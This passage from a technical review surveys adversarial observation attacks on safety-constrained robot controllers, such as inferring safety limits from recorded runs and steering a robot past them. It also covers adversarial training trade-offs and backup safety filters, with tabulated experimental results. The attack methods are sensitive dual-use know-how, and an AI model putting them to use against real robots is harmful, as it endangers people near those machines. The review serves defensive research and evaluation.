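*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) used similar access to make a robot carry out a task the attacker chooses. For example, an attacker might want a self-driving car to slow down at a particular crossing and cause a traffic jam. The attacker first records the desired behaviour, then learns to choose false readings that make the robot's behaviour hard to distinguish from those recordings. In the most restricted version, the attacker sees what the robot observes but not what it does in response.

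The main tests used a simulated robot arm and pairs of opposite tasks. Under the most restricted attack, an arm trained to open a window closed it instead, scoring 4,036 points for closing, compared with 4,543 for an arm trained to close it and 947 under random noise. The reverse attack mostly failed, scoring 557 of a possible 4,508 points for opening the window. Yamabe and colleagues think some pairs of behaviours are too different for small false readings to turn one into the other.

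Earlier targeted-behaviour attacks required the policy's weights. One of them, Bai and colleagues' *RAT* (2024), learns the desired behaviour from human preferences instead of recordings. Yamabe and colleagues' attack doesn't need the weights, but the target controller has to run throughout the adversary's training. An attacker without a copy of the controller would have to train the adversary on the real robot, and somebody would probably notice.

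*Vulnerability Exploration of Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems via STL Mining* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) inferred safety limits from 100 recorded runs. In one task, the robot had to stay within 1 metre of a centre line, and the inferred limit was 1.009 metres. In another, the speed limit was 0.2282 m/s, and the inferred limit was 0.2265 m/s. The recordings must include the safety cost of each step, and the attacker has to guess the general form of the safety rule.

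Knowing the limit almost exactly helped little without the policy. In the centre-line task, at the largest budget, an attacker with full access scored 0.57 on the study's measure of harm per unit of budget. An attacker who knew the policy but not the physics scored 0.50, while one who knew the physics but not the policy scored 0.01, the same as random noise. This last attacker used a substitute policy trained on the same task under the inferred limit. The substitute earned 83% of the target's reward, but a policy can do a task well and still respond to a false reading differently from the target.

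| Attack | What the attacker needs beforehand |
|---|---|
| Maximum cost and maximum reward (Liu and colleagues) | Policy weights and estimates of future cost or reward |
| *RAT* | Policy weights and human preferences about the desired behaviour |
| Behaviour imitation (Yamabe and colleagues) | The running controller and recordings of the desired behaviour |
| Reversed safety rule, weakest version (Jiang and colleagues) | The written safety rule and a simulator |
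| Inferred limits, weakest version (Fan and colleagues) | 100 recordings with safety costs, the form of the rule and a simulator |
| *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* | 20 recordings of safe behaviour, the task's reward and a way to practise the task |

All of these attackers must also be able to change the robot's readings during the attack, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

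### What the recordings reveal

The demonstration-guided attack learns three things from the recordings. The first is a guess at the safety rule, which it gets through inverse constrained reinforcement learning. This method infers the rule from the reward and the recorded behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is given the rule and the reward and looks for the best behaviour. It trains a learner to earn as much reward as possible and compares it with the recorded controller. If the learner keeps entering rewarding states that the recorded controller never enters, those states are probably forbidden.

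Suppose a car earns reward for distance, and its recorded speed is often 1.4 m/s but never above 1.5 m/s. A learner without a speed limit would drive much faster. The obvious explanation is a limit near 1.5 m/s, although the recordings don't include one. An attacker can thus infer the limit by comparing the recorded behaviour with the tempting policies from the previous section.

The second is a stand-in policy, which responds to observations roughly as the recorded controller did. The third is a motion model, which predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Together they let the attacker estimate what action a false reading would cause, where that action would take the robot, and how dangerous the new state would be, without testing anything on the real controller.

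### Why the attack works on the real controller

The safety rule is part of the task, so it is the same for the stand-in and the real controller. For the attack to transfer, the two policies only need to respond to false readings in broadly similar ways.

A stand-in that only roughly matches the controller can still make an attack much more effective than random noise. In the toy calculation from the first section, a fully informed attacker shifted the policy's output by 1,050 units, and random noise shifted it by about 32. Suppose the stand-in gives the right direction for only 60% of the 1,050 inputs. Then 630 changes push the output the harmful way and 420 push it back, for a net shift of 210 units, more than six times the effect of random noise.

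The team tested the rule and the stand-in separately on the Circle and Run tasks, using a simulated car and drone in runs of up to 300 steps. The table gives the average safety cost per run at a budget of 0.10. The "scrambled" rule was trained on shuffled labels, so it contained no information about which states are forbidden.

| Task | Random noise | Scrambled rule, real policy | Inferred rule, real policy | Inferred rule, stand-in policy |
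|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 39.1 | 52.8 | 100.7 | 96.8 |
| CarRun | 34.0 | 49.8 | 70.2 | 58.5 |
| DroneCircle | 11.7 | 14.9 | 68.8 | 43.2 |
| DroneRun | 128.8 | 83.9 | 267.1 | 65.6 |

The inferred rule made the attack stronger on every task. On CarCircle, replacing the real policy with the stand-in barely weakened the attack. On DroneRun, the same change removed three quarters of the attack's effect, and the attack did less harm than random noise. The rule was good enough on DroneRun, so the stand-in was probably the weak part.

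### Results in simulation

The main experiment added a driving simulator, MetaDrive, in which the safety cost counts steps above 10 km/h. The experiment used three budgets for each of the five tasks, giving 15 conditions.

| Task | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest budget | Cost at largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| CarCircle | 1.1 | 80.6 | 124.8 |
| CarRun | 0.1 | 1.9 | 256.6 |
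| DroneCircle | 0.2 | 27.2 | 54.8 |
| DroneRun | 0 | 8.7 | 256.1 |

The attack did more harm than every baseline that used equally little information about the controller in 12 of the 15 conditions, but these baselines were all forms of random noise and so are weak comparisons. In 7 of the 12, the attack also did more harm than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, which had access to the controller's internals but are limited by the accuracy of its cost and reward estimates.

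A tougher comparison was with three attacks that used the same 20 recordings but only pushed the robot away from its recorded behaviour, without inferring a rule. The full attack beat the best of them in 9 of 12 conditions. On CarCircle at a budget of 0.10, for example, it caused a cost of 97, compared with 63.

An operator who watched only the reward could have missed the attack on MetaDrive, where the car earned between 247 and 256 points under attack and 257 without it. The harm was also modest, since 12 speeding steps are about 1% of a full run. On DroneRun, the reward rose from 829 to 964 and the cost from 9 to 256 as the budget grew. Both rewards are well below the 1,137 points the drone earned without an attack, so an alarm for low reward could have caught that attack.

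### Recordings of a different controller

An operator might respond by keeping all recordings of its robot private. To test this defence, the team attacked one controller using recordings of another trained separately for the same task. Across 11 pairs of controllers and three budgets, the median cost was 1.03 times the cost with the target's own recordings.

The attack sometimes worked much better with the other controller's recordings. Unsafe steps were extremely rare on CarRun, and the attack failed to infer a useful rule from the targets' own recordings. Switching to another controller's recordings raised the cost at a budget of 0.10 from 4.9 to 102.4 for one car and from 0 to 129.8 for a second. An attacker whose first set of recordings doesn't work can therefore try another.

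The attack also looks weaker on this larger set of controllers. It beat random noise in only 19 of 33 conditions when it used the target's own recordings, and in 25 when it used another controller's. The team didn't test recordings from a different task or from a robot that moves differently.

### The test on a small robot

The physical test used a ROSMASTER R2, a small wheeled robot, on an indoor track. Its policy steered using a camera and had learned to stay below 0.36 m/s most of the time. The software compressed each camera image into 128 numbers and added the measured speed and turning rate. The attack changed each of these 130 numbers by up to 0.1.

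| Attack | Runs in which the robot left the track |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 |
| Random noise | 0 of 5 |
| Largest change in the stand-in's action (two versions) | 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 |
| Maximum cost, using the real cost estimate | 3 of 10 |
| Demonstration-guided attack | 17 of 19 |
| The same attack with the real policy's weights | 5 of 5 |

The difference between 17 of 19 and 0 of 20 is far too large to be due to chance. The two action-changing attacks used the same stand-in policy without the inferred rule, so aiming at danger again helped. The maximum-cost attack mostly made the robot slow down.

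The attacker in this test had already compromised the perception software, and nobody tried to fool the camera itself. To do that, a false image would have to produce the right changes after compression, from whatever angle the robot saw it. The test also used a single small robot that moved no faster than a slow walking pace, so the result is weak evidence about the margin of a heavier or faster machine.

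Other studies have attacked robots through their cameras, though not robots trained with a safety limit. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) reports that printed patches cut a real robot arm's average success rate from 68.0% to 20.3%. Such attacks can also transfer between policies. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) computed a patch on one simulated robot policy and used it on another, whose success rate fell from 99% to about 37%. The adversarial objects in *Beyond the Patch* (2026) also fooled policies whose network architecture the attacker didn't know. All three studies measured whether the robot failed at its task, not whether it broke a safety limit.

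### How an early crash hides harm

Safety cost usually adds up over a run, so a robot that crashes early has less time to accumulate it. On DroneCircle, raising the attack budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the share of unsafe steps from 9.2% to 26.4% and the share of runs that ended early from 4% to 94%. The total cost peaked and then fell, even though the attack was becoming more dangerous.

Total cost can make a drone that crashes look slightly safer than one that keeps flying. A drone that is unsafe in 9.2% of 300 steps has a total cost of about 28, while one that is unsafe in 26.4% of steps but crashes after 100 has a total of about 26. The problem is even clearer in MetaDrive, where collisions end the run but add nothing to the cost, so a car that crashes in its first second without speeding gets a perfect safety score.

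Evaluations should therefore report safety cost alongside reward and the share of runs that end early. The reward shows whether the safety cost is low because the robot barely moved, and the share of early endings shows whether it is low because the robot crashed. The physical test instead counted as unsafe every step after the robot left the track. By this measure, an average of 65% of steps were unsafe under the demonstration-guided attack, compared with 9% without an attack.

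### Which defences helped

The team attacked the defended policies that Liu and colleagues released, again at a budget of 0.10. The table gives the average safety cost for one trained copy of each policy.

| Defence | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Trained against the maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Trained against the maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
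| Trained with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Smoothness penalty with the maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothness penalty with the maximum-reward attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | excluded |

On DroneRun, the three policies trained with disturbances had costs of 108 to 259, compared with 66 for the undefended one. These defences failed against an attack they hadn't been trained for, but the comparison doesn't establish that the training made the drone less safe. The 66 comes from the one task where the stand-in worked badly, and the same undefended drone had a cost of 267 when the attacker knew its policy. The budget was also four times the one Liu and colleagues had used for drones.

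The smoothness penalty lowered the cost on every task. Its best variant cut the cost on CarCircle from 97 to 0.8. The cost rose to 7.5 when the attacker had the real policy's weights, so some of the apparent protection came from the weakness of the attacker's stand-in policy. The penalty can also make a robot much worse at its job. On DroneRun, the reward without an attack fell from 1,137 to 553, and the team excluded one variant because it earned almost no reward. With only one trained copy per defence, small differences in the table could be due to chance.

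Yamabe and colleagues found a similar pattern with their robot arms. Their strongest attack earned 4,505 points for closing the window with an undefended arm and 4,270 with an adversarially trained one, but only 485 with a smoothed one. They also proposed a penalty that is strongest at the start of a run, because an early mistake affects everything that follows. Compared with the ordinary penalty, it gave similar protection on most tasks and raised the reward without an attack by an average of 28%. This suits an arm that performs a short task, but a robot that works for hours can be attacked at any time, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the penalty is below 1% of its initial strength after 500 steps.

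Adding noise to the recordings before releasing them was not a reliable defence. On DroneCircle it usually weakened the attack, but it also made the recordings much less useful to honest users, as a policy trained to imitate them earned at most 387 points instead of 740. On DroneRun, the noise made the attack up to 25 times as harmful at the two smaller budgets.

Driving further below the limit worked better. CarRun policies trained with another algorithm, FOCOPS, drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward than the standard car. They had no safety cost at budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker knew their weights. At 0.20 their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the standard car, so their margin is below 0.20.

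## When adversarial training makes a robot less safe

The smoothness penalty that best protected the simulated drone in the previous section also halved the drone's reward when there was no attack. That may only make a drone fly more slowly, but a car that steers less accurately can leave the road even without an attack. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) argued in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* that training a robot to withstand attacks introduces new errors in ordinary use, and that these errors outweigh the protection.

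### From small changes to safety domains

Their networks learned by supervision, which means that each training example paired a sensor reading with the correct output. In this setting, adversarial training replaces every reading with the most harmful one nearby:

minimise the average over all examples of ( maximum of L( yᵢ, f(x̃) ) over all x̃ within ε of xᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a recorded reading, yᵢ is its correct output, f is the network and L measures the size of the error.

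Many dangers don't fit inside a small region around a recorded reading. A robot should never drive forward when something is right in front of it, whatever the rest of the scene looks like, and two such scenes can differ in hundreds of numbers. Lechner and colleagues therefore let the engineer define any set of readings D, called a safety domain, together with an output z that is correct throughout it. Training then minimises

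average ordinary error + λ × average over all domains of ( maximum of L( z, f(x̃) ) over all x̃ in D )

Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain is a small region around one recorded reading. An engineer can estimate the maximum error in a domain by searching for bad readings or by computing an upper limit on the error, much as WocaR does for actions. Only the upper limit can prove that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the domain.

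### Three types of error

Lechner and colleagues sort a controller's mistakes by where they occur. Let η be the largest acceptable error.

- A **transient error** exceeds η at one reading but not at any other reading close to it. For example, a car on an empty road brakes hard because of one camera frame with an odd shadow, then drives on normally.
- A **systematic error** exceeds η at every reading, as in a car that always steers two degrees too far to the right.
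- A **conditional error** exceeds η on average in one set of situations but not outside it. A car might drive well in general but steer badly whenever a parked lorry is close.

Their main theorem concerns conditional errors. Training continues until the worst error in every safety domain is at most δ. The proof assumes that the total training error stays at or above δ and that the network does no better on new data than on its training data. It follows that

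average error inside the domains ≤ δ ≤ average error outside them

The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. It also compares two parts of one network's behaviour, so it doesn't establish that ordinary training would have done better outside the domains.

To locate the added errors, Lechner and colleagues assume that a training example affects the network only near that example, and that retraining alone introduces no errors. Under these assumptions, any error the safety rule adds must lie just outside a domain. (The inequality in the paper's formula is reversed, but the errors are near the edge in both its text and its experiment.) For example, if a rule forbids driving forward with an obstacle at 20 cm, the robot is most likely to misjudge an obstacle at 30 cm.

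### A robot that follows a person

The team tested this on a four-wheeled robot that follows a person at a distance of about 1 metre. One network read hand gestures from a camera and switched the following mode on or off. A second network received 541 distances from a laser scanner and chose one of seven movements. The team trained four versions of the second network, with increasingly strict rules against driving forward, and tested each in seven scenarios.

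| Level | No forward movement if | Accuracy on held-out scans | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring distances are below 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | Any one distance is below 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| 3 | As level 2, with the other distances up to 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The network without a rule did best, even though an artificial scan could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm ahead. The proofs rule this out for the other three networks. At level 1 the robot failed to get around some boxes and through a narrow hallway, and at level 2 it also failed at a gate. These failures happened only while the robot was moving forward, close to the edge of a safety domain, as the theory predicts. The level 3 network got 57.3% of its training examples right, so it had barely learned the task.

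The gesture network had ordinary adversarial training, with attacks that changed each colour value by up to 1 or 2 steps on the 8-bit scale. Without this training, the robot wrongly switched mode twice across seven scenarios. It also did so twice after training with changes of up to 1 step, but 18 times after training with changes of up to 2 steps. The mistakes occurred in all seven scenarios, so Lechner and colleagues class them as transient errors.

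Seven scenarios are too few to show a difference between level 0 and level 1, but the drop to zero at level 3 and the rise to 18 misread gestures are hard to attribute to chance. A robot that starts moving without a command is a hazard, while a failed following scenario is weaker evidence of danger because the paper reports only that the robot didn't complete it.

Whether the protection is worth these errors depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary robot crashes in 0.1% of normal runs and 90% of attacked runs, while an adversarially trained robot crashes in 2% of normal runs and 10% of attacked runs. The trained robot crashes less often overall only if more than about 2.3% of runs are attacked.

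### Where nearby readings need different actions

Behind these results is a simple argument:

1. Adversarial training pushes the network to give the same output for every reading within ε of a recorded one.
2. Some situations that need different actions produce readings that close together.
3. No single output is right for both, so the robot makes a mistake in at least one of them.

The first step describes the method and the third follows logically, but the second depends on the task. The braking robot from earlier needs 1 metre to stop. If its distance reading can be wrong by up to ε metres, it must brake whenever the reading is 1 + ε metres or less. When the error makes the wall look ε metres closer than it is, the robot brakes at a true distance of 1 + 2ε metres and stops 2ε metres short of the wall.

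If the robot only has to avoid the wall, stopping early does no harm, so safety and usefulness don't conflict at any budget ε. If it must stop within 0.3 m of the wall to unload, no rule based on a single reading can keep it both safe and useful once ε exceeds 0.15 m, though a second sensor or a memory of earlier readings might.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, proved that if the best action is the same for every permitted false reading as for the true state, the policy that earns the most without an attack is also the best one under the worst attack. They argue that states that break this condition are rare in complex tasks, because they lie close to states in which two actions are equally good. But a state that is rare among all possible states can still occur in every run, as the braking robot's braking point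 does.

The theorem also covers only tasks with a finite number of actions. A walking robot's best joint targets change slightly with every change in posture, so the condition almost never holds exactly, although a slightly wrong target usually does little harm. Some attacks break the condition completely, since removing a pedestrian from a camera image changes the best action. CAR-DQN, the training method that Li and colleagues built on this theorem, was among the defences that failed against generated camera images in the driving simulator.

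### What newer methods changed

In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models to test whether newer techniques prevent the loss of accuracy caused by adversarial training. They tried larger networks, smoother activation functions, a stronger penalty on large weights and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They also tried adversarial weight perturbation, which adds harmful noise to the network's own weights during training.

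The clearest evidence about safety comes from the driving task. Networks learned to steer from recordings of a human driver in summer and winter, then drove a simulated car 100 times in each of four conditions (summer, winter, autumn and night) without any adversarial attacks. Most of the networks with ordinary training completed all 200 summer and winter drives without leaving the road. Large networks and vision transformers tolerated heavy adversarial training better than the others, but no network drove safely at the larger training budgets. Adversarial training also made driving much worse in the unfamiliar conditions, especially in autumn.

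The results on the gesture task were more encouraging. The next table shows accuracy on 459 new photographs without an attack, and on held-out images from the original set when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 steps.

| Network and training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ordinary | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50, adversarial | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Large vision transformer, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
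| Large vision transformer, adversarial | 47.2% | 58.0% |
| Large vision transformer, adversarial with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The combination in the last row is about five percentage points less accurate than the best ordinary network (a small vision transformer, at 94.1%) and no less accurate than the same network trained normally. Lechner and colleagues still conclude that the loss of accuracy outweighs the improvements from newer methods by an order of magnitude. That fairly describes most of their models but not this one, which falls just short of the 90% accuracy the physical robot needs.

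Some of the apparent robustness in these experiments is worthless. After adversarial training with a budget of 8, a medium-sized network, ResNet101, scored 43.9% under attack and 41.7% on the new photographs. These scores are close to the share of images that show the "idle" gesture, which is about 45% of the original images and 41% of the new ones. The network had probably learned to answer "idle" for every image, so altering an image could not change its answer.

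Enlarging the network from 360,000 to 5.7 million weights helped the laser-guided robot only slightly, raising accuracy at safety level 2 from 76.3% to 78.5%. Earlier tests on the physical robot suggested that it needs more than 80% accuracy, and no network trained with a safety rule reached that.

### How far this carries to reinforcement learning

The networks in both studies copied fixed answers, so they could not avoid a difficult situation by behaving differently earlier. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can, for example, slow the robot before a narrow gap or lower its body before rough ground, so that it no longer needs to react as sharply. The conflict between nearby readings therefore carries over to reinforcement learning only when the task gives the policy no way to avoid it.

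In reinforcement learning, however, an adversary that is too strong can also keep the policy from learning its task, as with RARL. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on four simulated robots by comparing ordinary PPO with training against the strongest observation attack and with the paper's own method, BAR-PPO. Each entry gives the reward without an attack and then the lowest average reward under six attacks.

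| Simulated body | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 2,101 → 1,001 | 3,684 → 1,340 |
| Walker | 4,662 → 336 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 4,732 → 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 4,837 → 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 1,709 → 1,648 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary cut the normal reward by 32% to 72%. BAR-PPO lost at most 7% and did better under attack on every robot body, so robustness did not require the larger loss. Li and colleagues attribute that loss to training getting stuck at policies that are robust but poor. A strong adversary sharply lowers the value of every fragile policy, so any small change to one of these robust policies makes it worse. In a toy task with two states and two actions, training got stuck this way from about a third of the starting policies.

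BAR-PPO mixes ordinary training with training against an adversary that looks for the largest change in the robot's action instead of the largest loss of reward. This makes the adversary gentler while still penalising abrupt reactions.

All of these figures measure reward, which can stay high even when a policy becomes less safe. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with safety limits, policies trained with the original smoothness penalty kept their reward very well but broke their safety limits under attack in most tasks.

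### The claim that robust policies are "neither robust nor safe"

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, NeurIPS workshop, 2024) claims more broadly that adversarially trained policies are neither robust nor safe. It summarises several earlier studies, all of which used Atari games.

Attacks still work on defended policies. Korkmaz computed attacks on an ordinary policy and applied them to one trained with the smoothness penalty. The attacks removed 40% of the achievable score in RoadRunner, 76% in BankHeist and all of it in Pong, while random noise removed between 2% and 6%. This shows that the defence is incomplete, but not that it is worse than none, because the comparison doesn't include an undefended policy under the same attacks.

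Adversarial training can also make a policy more vulnerable to ordinary changes to the image. The main evidence is in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023), whose tests included changes in brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations and compression artefacts. Raising every pixel's brightness value by 3.1 to 20 destroyed the score of an adversarially trained policy but hardly affected an ordinary one. Korkmaz argues that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, so training against them leaves a policy exposed to broad changes such as brightness.

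Blur had the opposite effect in BankHeist, where the ordinary policy lost 98% of its score and the policy with the smoothness penalty lost 0.3%. Most of the other changes in the same comparison, at the fixed strengths used, ruined both kinds of policy, so they don't show which is more robust. The evidence supports the claim that adversarial training can make a camera policy more fragile to changes it didn't cover, which is narrower than the workshop paper's claim. That fragility is a concern for an outdoor robot in changing light, and it agrees with the results of the autumn drives above. None of these experiments counted unsafe events, so they provide little evidence about safety.

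### Cases in which robust training cost little

The repaired ANYmal controller followed its commanded speed as accurately as before, and it had started from a controller that already walked well. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) tests how much this starting point matters. Policies were first trained on recorded data, then trained further in simulation while an adversary changed each motor command by up to 30% (50% for Ant) to imitate faulty motors. The scores below are given first without and then with such an attack, on a scale where an expert policy scores 100.

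| Simulated body | Recordings only | Continued without attacks | Continued with attacks | From scratch with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 111 → 14 | 89 → 17 | 84 → 84 | 81 → 57 |
| HalfCheetah | 97 → 12 | 93 → 41 | 90 → 55 | 34 → 28 |
| Ant | 120 → −21 | 128 → 33 | 130 → 92 | 34 → 24 |

The hopper loses 27 points after adversarial training, but it also loses 23 when training continues without attacks. The attacks themselves account for about four points on the hopper, three on HalfCheetah, and none on Ant. Training from scratch under attack was far worse for two of the three robots.

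Ayabe and colleagues also tried raising the frequency of attacks when the robot's score improved and lowering it when the score dropped. After three million steps, the hopper trained this way scored 98 without an attack, compared with 77 when the frequency rose steadily, and the two versions did about equally well under attack. But the hopper that scored 98 had scored 75 a million steps earlier, so part of that gap may depend on when training stopped.

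How often the adversary attacks during a run also matters. Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained the G1 humanoid against one adversary that chose when to attack and another that attacked at every step. In simulation without disturbances, the policies trained under constant attack did worse than those trained with domain randomisation, which the team attributes to excessive caution. The policy trained against the selective adversary followed commanded speeds slightly more accurately than the domain-randomised one even without disturbances, with an error of 0.195 m/s instead of 0.206. On the real robot, it completed a 48-second dance during which the domain-randomised policy became unstable after 26 seconds.

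The comparison makes adversarial training look slightly better than it is, because domain randomisation also reduces performance. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (2025) reports that four-legged robots trained with domain randomisation earn less reward and walk with their bodies lower, as a precaution against unexpected disturbances. A robot that has to work outside a simulator needs some preparation of this kind, so the useful question for an engineer is how much further adversarial training reduces performance.

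Training against attacks of one constant strength can also create a weakness. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* found that policies trained this way withstood attacks of that strength but not much weaker or stronger ones. Varying the strength randomly during training widened the range of strengths they could withstand. Adjusting the strength to keep the task solvable worked better still, both under attack and without one. An engineer who tests a robot only at the strength used in training could overestimate its safety margin, because a weaker attack might do more harm.

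## Backup controllers that override the learned one

Adversarial training changes the policy itself, so a robot that loses skill in training is also less skilled on ordinary days. A safety filter, also known as a shield, leaves the policy unchanged and adds a second controller that takes over only in danger. At each decision:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the backup controller could still keep the robot safe after that action.
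3. If so, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the backup controller takes over.

For the braking robot, the backup is the brake, and the monitor checks that there is still room to stop. No check this simple works for a walking robot, because its tilt alone doesn't show whether it can recover.

### The states from which a robot can stay safe

A monitor that only checks for failure reacts too late. A robot toppling sideways has not yet hit the ground, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore needs to check whether the robot is in the robust safe set, which contains every state from which some controller can keep the robot from ever failing, whatever the adversary does within its budget.

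Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, define this set through a game between a controller and an adversary. Let g(x) be the distance from failure in state x, with negative values for failed states. The value of the game is

V(x) = maximum over controllers of minimum over adversaries of ( smallest g(xₜ) in the run )

= maximum over u of minimum over d of min( g(x), V(f(x, u, d)) )

Here u is the robot's action, d is the disturbance and f gives the next state. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) is at least zero. In the first line, a run's score is its closest approach to failure. The second line allows V to be computed one step at a time.

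Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle and can turn left or right. After a left turn, the adversary can push it into a state worth 0.3 or one worth 0.1. After a right turn, the adversary can push it into a state worth 0.6 or one worth −0.2. The left turn guarantees at least 0.1 and the right turn only −0.2, so V is the larger of the two, 0.1. A perfect filter would allow the left turn and override the right one, even though the right turn could lead to the state worth 0.6.

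Engineers can compute V on a grid only for robots with at most about five or six state variables. Hsu and colleagues used a grid of 91 million cells for a small car with five variables. A standard model of a four-legged robot has 36 variables, and a grid with just two values for each would have 69 billion cells. Filters for such robots therefore rely on learned approximations or simplified models.

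### A detector trained on earlier attacks

*Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* (Xiong, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents a filter built without computing a safe set. The attack in the paper shifts the robot's actual state slightly at some point in an otherwise safe run, as a bump in the ground or a gust of wind might. The policy then receives a correct reading of the new state, so this isn't an observation attack.

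To find harmful shifts, the team scored each run by its most dangerous moment. For Ant, the simulated four-legged robot, the score was the lowest body height minus 0.26, and a negative score meant failure. The search used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. For each state along a run, it tried 10 random shifts and then 30 chosen by the model. On the humanoid, it changed only the nine variables that seemed to matter most.

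The attacked runs supplied the training data for the filter. Its detector is a classifier trained to distinguish states in safe runs from states that followed a successful attack. The backup, an auxiliary policy, was trained by reinforcement learning. It earned one point whenever the detector classified the state as safe, plus a reward based on the safety score. At run time, the original policy acts unless the detector flags the current state.

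The table gives the share of unsafe runs without the filter, then two measures of how well the filter worked. Where a robot had several policies trained with different algorithms, the table gives the range across those policies.

| Simulated system | Unsafe, random shifts | Unsafe, searched shifts | Attacks on the original policy that the filter stopped | Reduction in unsafe states when attacking the filtered policy |
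|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.2–5.8% | 1.3–14.8% | 83–96% | 66–94% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.4–4.4% | 4.7–14.5% | 88–98% | 34–67% |
| Hopper | 0.4–1.7% | 2.0–5.3% | 91–98% | 28–48% |
| Humanoid | 0.4% | 2.0% | 92% | 23% |
| F-16 jet | 0.01% | 2.6% | 96% | 97% |

On simpler systems, including a pendulum and a helicopter, the filter stopped every attack. It had little effect on ordinary performance, changing reward by an average of 5.8%.

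The last two columns differ greatly for the walking robots. One hopper policy failed in 5.3% of attacked runs, and the filter stopped 98% of those attacks. But when the team searched for new attacks on the filtered hopper, unsafe states fell by only 28%, which corresponds to failures in about 3.8% of runs. An evaluation that only replayed the old attacks would have greatly overstated the protection.

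Xiong and colleagues offer no guarantee, because some shifts leave the robot in a state from which no controller could recover, and because the detector has learned only from attacks the search found.

### Checking the future against a learned adversary

ISAACS, a method by Hsu and colleagues, trains the backup controller against an adversary to prepare it for a wider range of disturbances. The training resembles RARL, but the players compete over the robot's closest approach to failure instead of its total reward. The adversary updates more often than the controller, and a leaderboard stores strong adversaries from earlier in training so that the controller doesn't overfit to the latest one.

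The test case was the small car, driving between obstacles on a straight road. The car has only five state variables, so the team could compare the learned results with a nearly exact solution. The network that estimates V had a false-safe rate of 1.4% and a false-unsafe rate of 20.4%. The learned backup failed in 10.4% of the states from which the best controller could stay safe.

The team then compared ways of using these networks in a filter. It picked 395 starting states from which the backup could keep the car safe but the ordinary driving policy would break a safety rule, and attacked the car with the worst-case disturbances from the grid solution.

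| How the monitor decides | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| The learned estimate of V is positive | 94% |
| The backup wins one simulated match against the learned adversary | 99% |
| The backup stays safe under every permitted disturbance | 100% |

For the last check, the monitor computes, for each future step, a region that contains every position the car could reach. If none of these regions touches an obstacle or the edge of the road, the car is provably safe for the whole lookahead, which was 50 steps (five seconds) in the best version. The proof needs a limit on the error from treating the car's motion as linear. In the experiment, the team covered this error by enlarging the disturbance range by 5%, so the guarantee holds only if that allowance is large enough.

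A simpler fix, in which the monitor required the estimate of V to exceed 0.05 instead of zero, also reached 100% in the test. But an engineer has to tune such a threshold by hand, and it provides no proof.

Checking every disturbance makes the filter cautious. Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2024) note in *Gameplay Filters* that this filter overrode the driver about five times as often as an ideal filter would. The group, led by Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton, therefore chose to check a single simulated match for walking robots instead.

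### The gameplay filter on four-legged robots

The gameplay filter starts a physics simulation from the robot's estimated state. In the simulation, the robot takes the proposed action, then the backup controller takes over while a learned adversary pushes the torso with up to 50 newtons. The filter allows the proposed action if the simulated robot reaches a stable crouch within three seconds and nothing except its feet touches the ground. Otherwise, the backup takes control of the real robot.

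Requiring the robot to reach the crouch is important because a filter that only checked for falls within its time limit could approve an action that makes the robot fall just afterwards. In simulation, the filter with the crouch condition kept every run safe even when it looked only 10 steps ahead, although it then intervened more often. Without this condition, short lookaheads led to more falls than having no filter.

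A lost match shows that some permitted sequence of pushes makes the simulated robot fail if the filter doesn't step in now. A won match is weaker evidence, because the learned adversary may have missed a more harmful push. The filter can therefore fail to step in when the robot is in danger.

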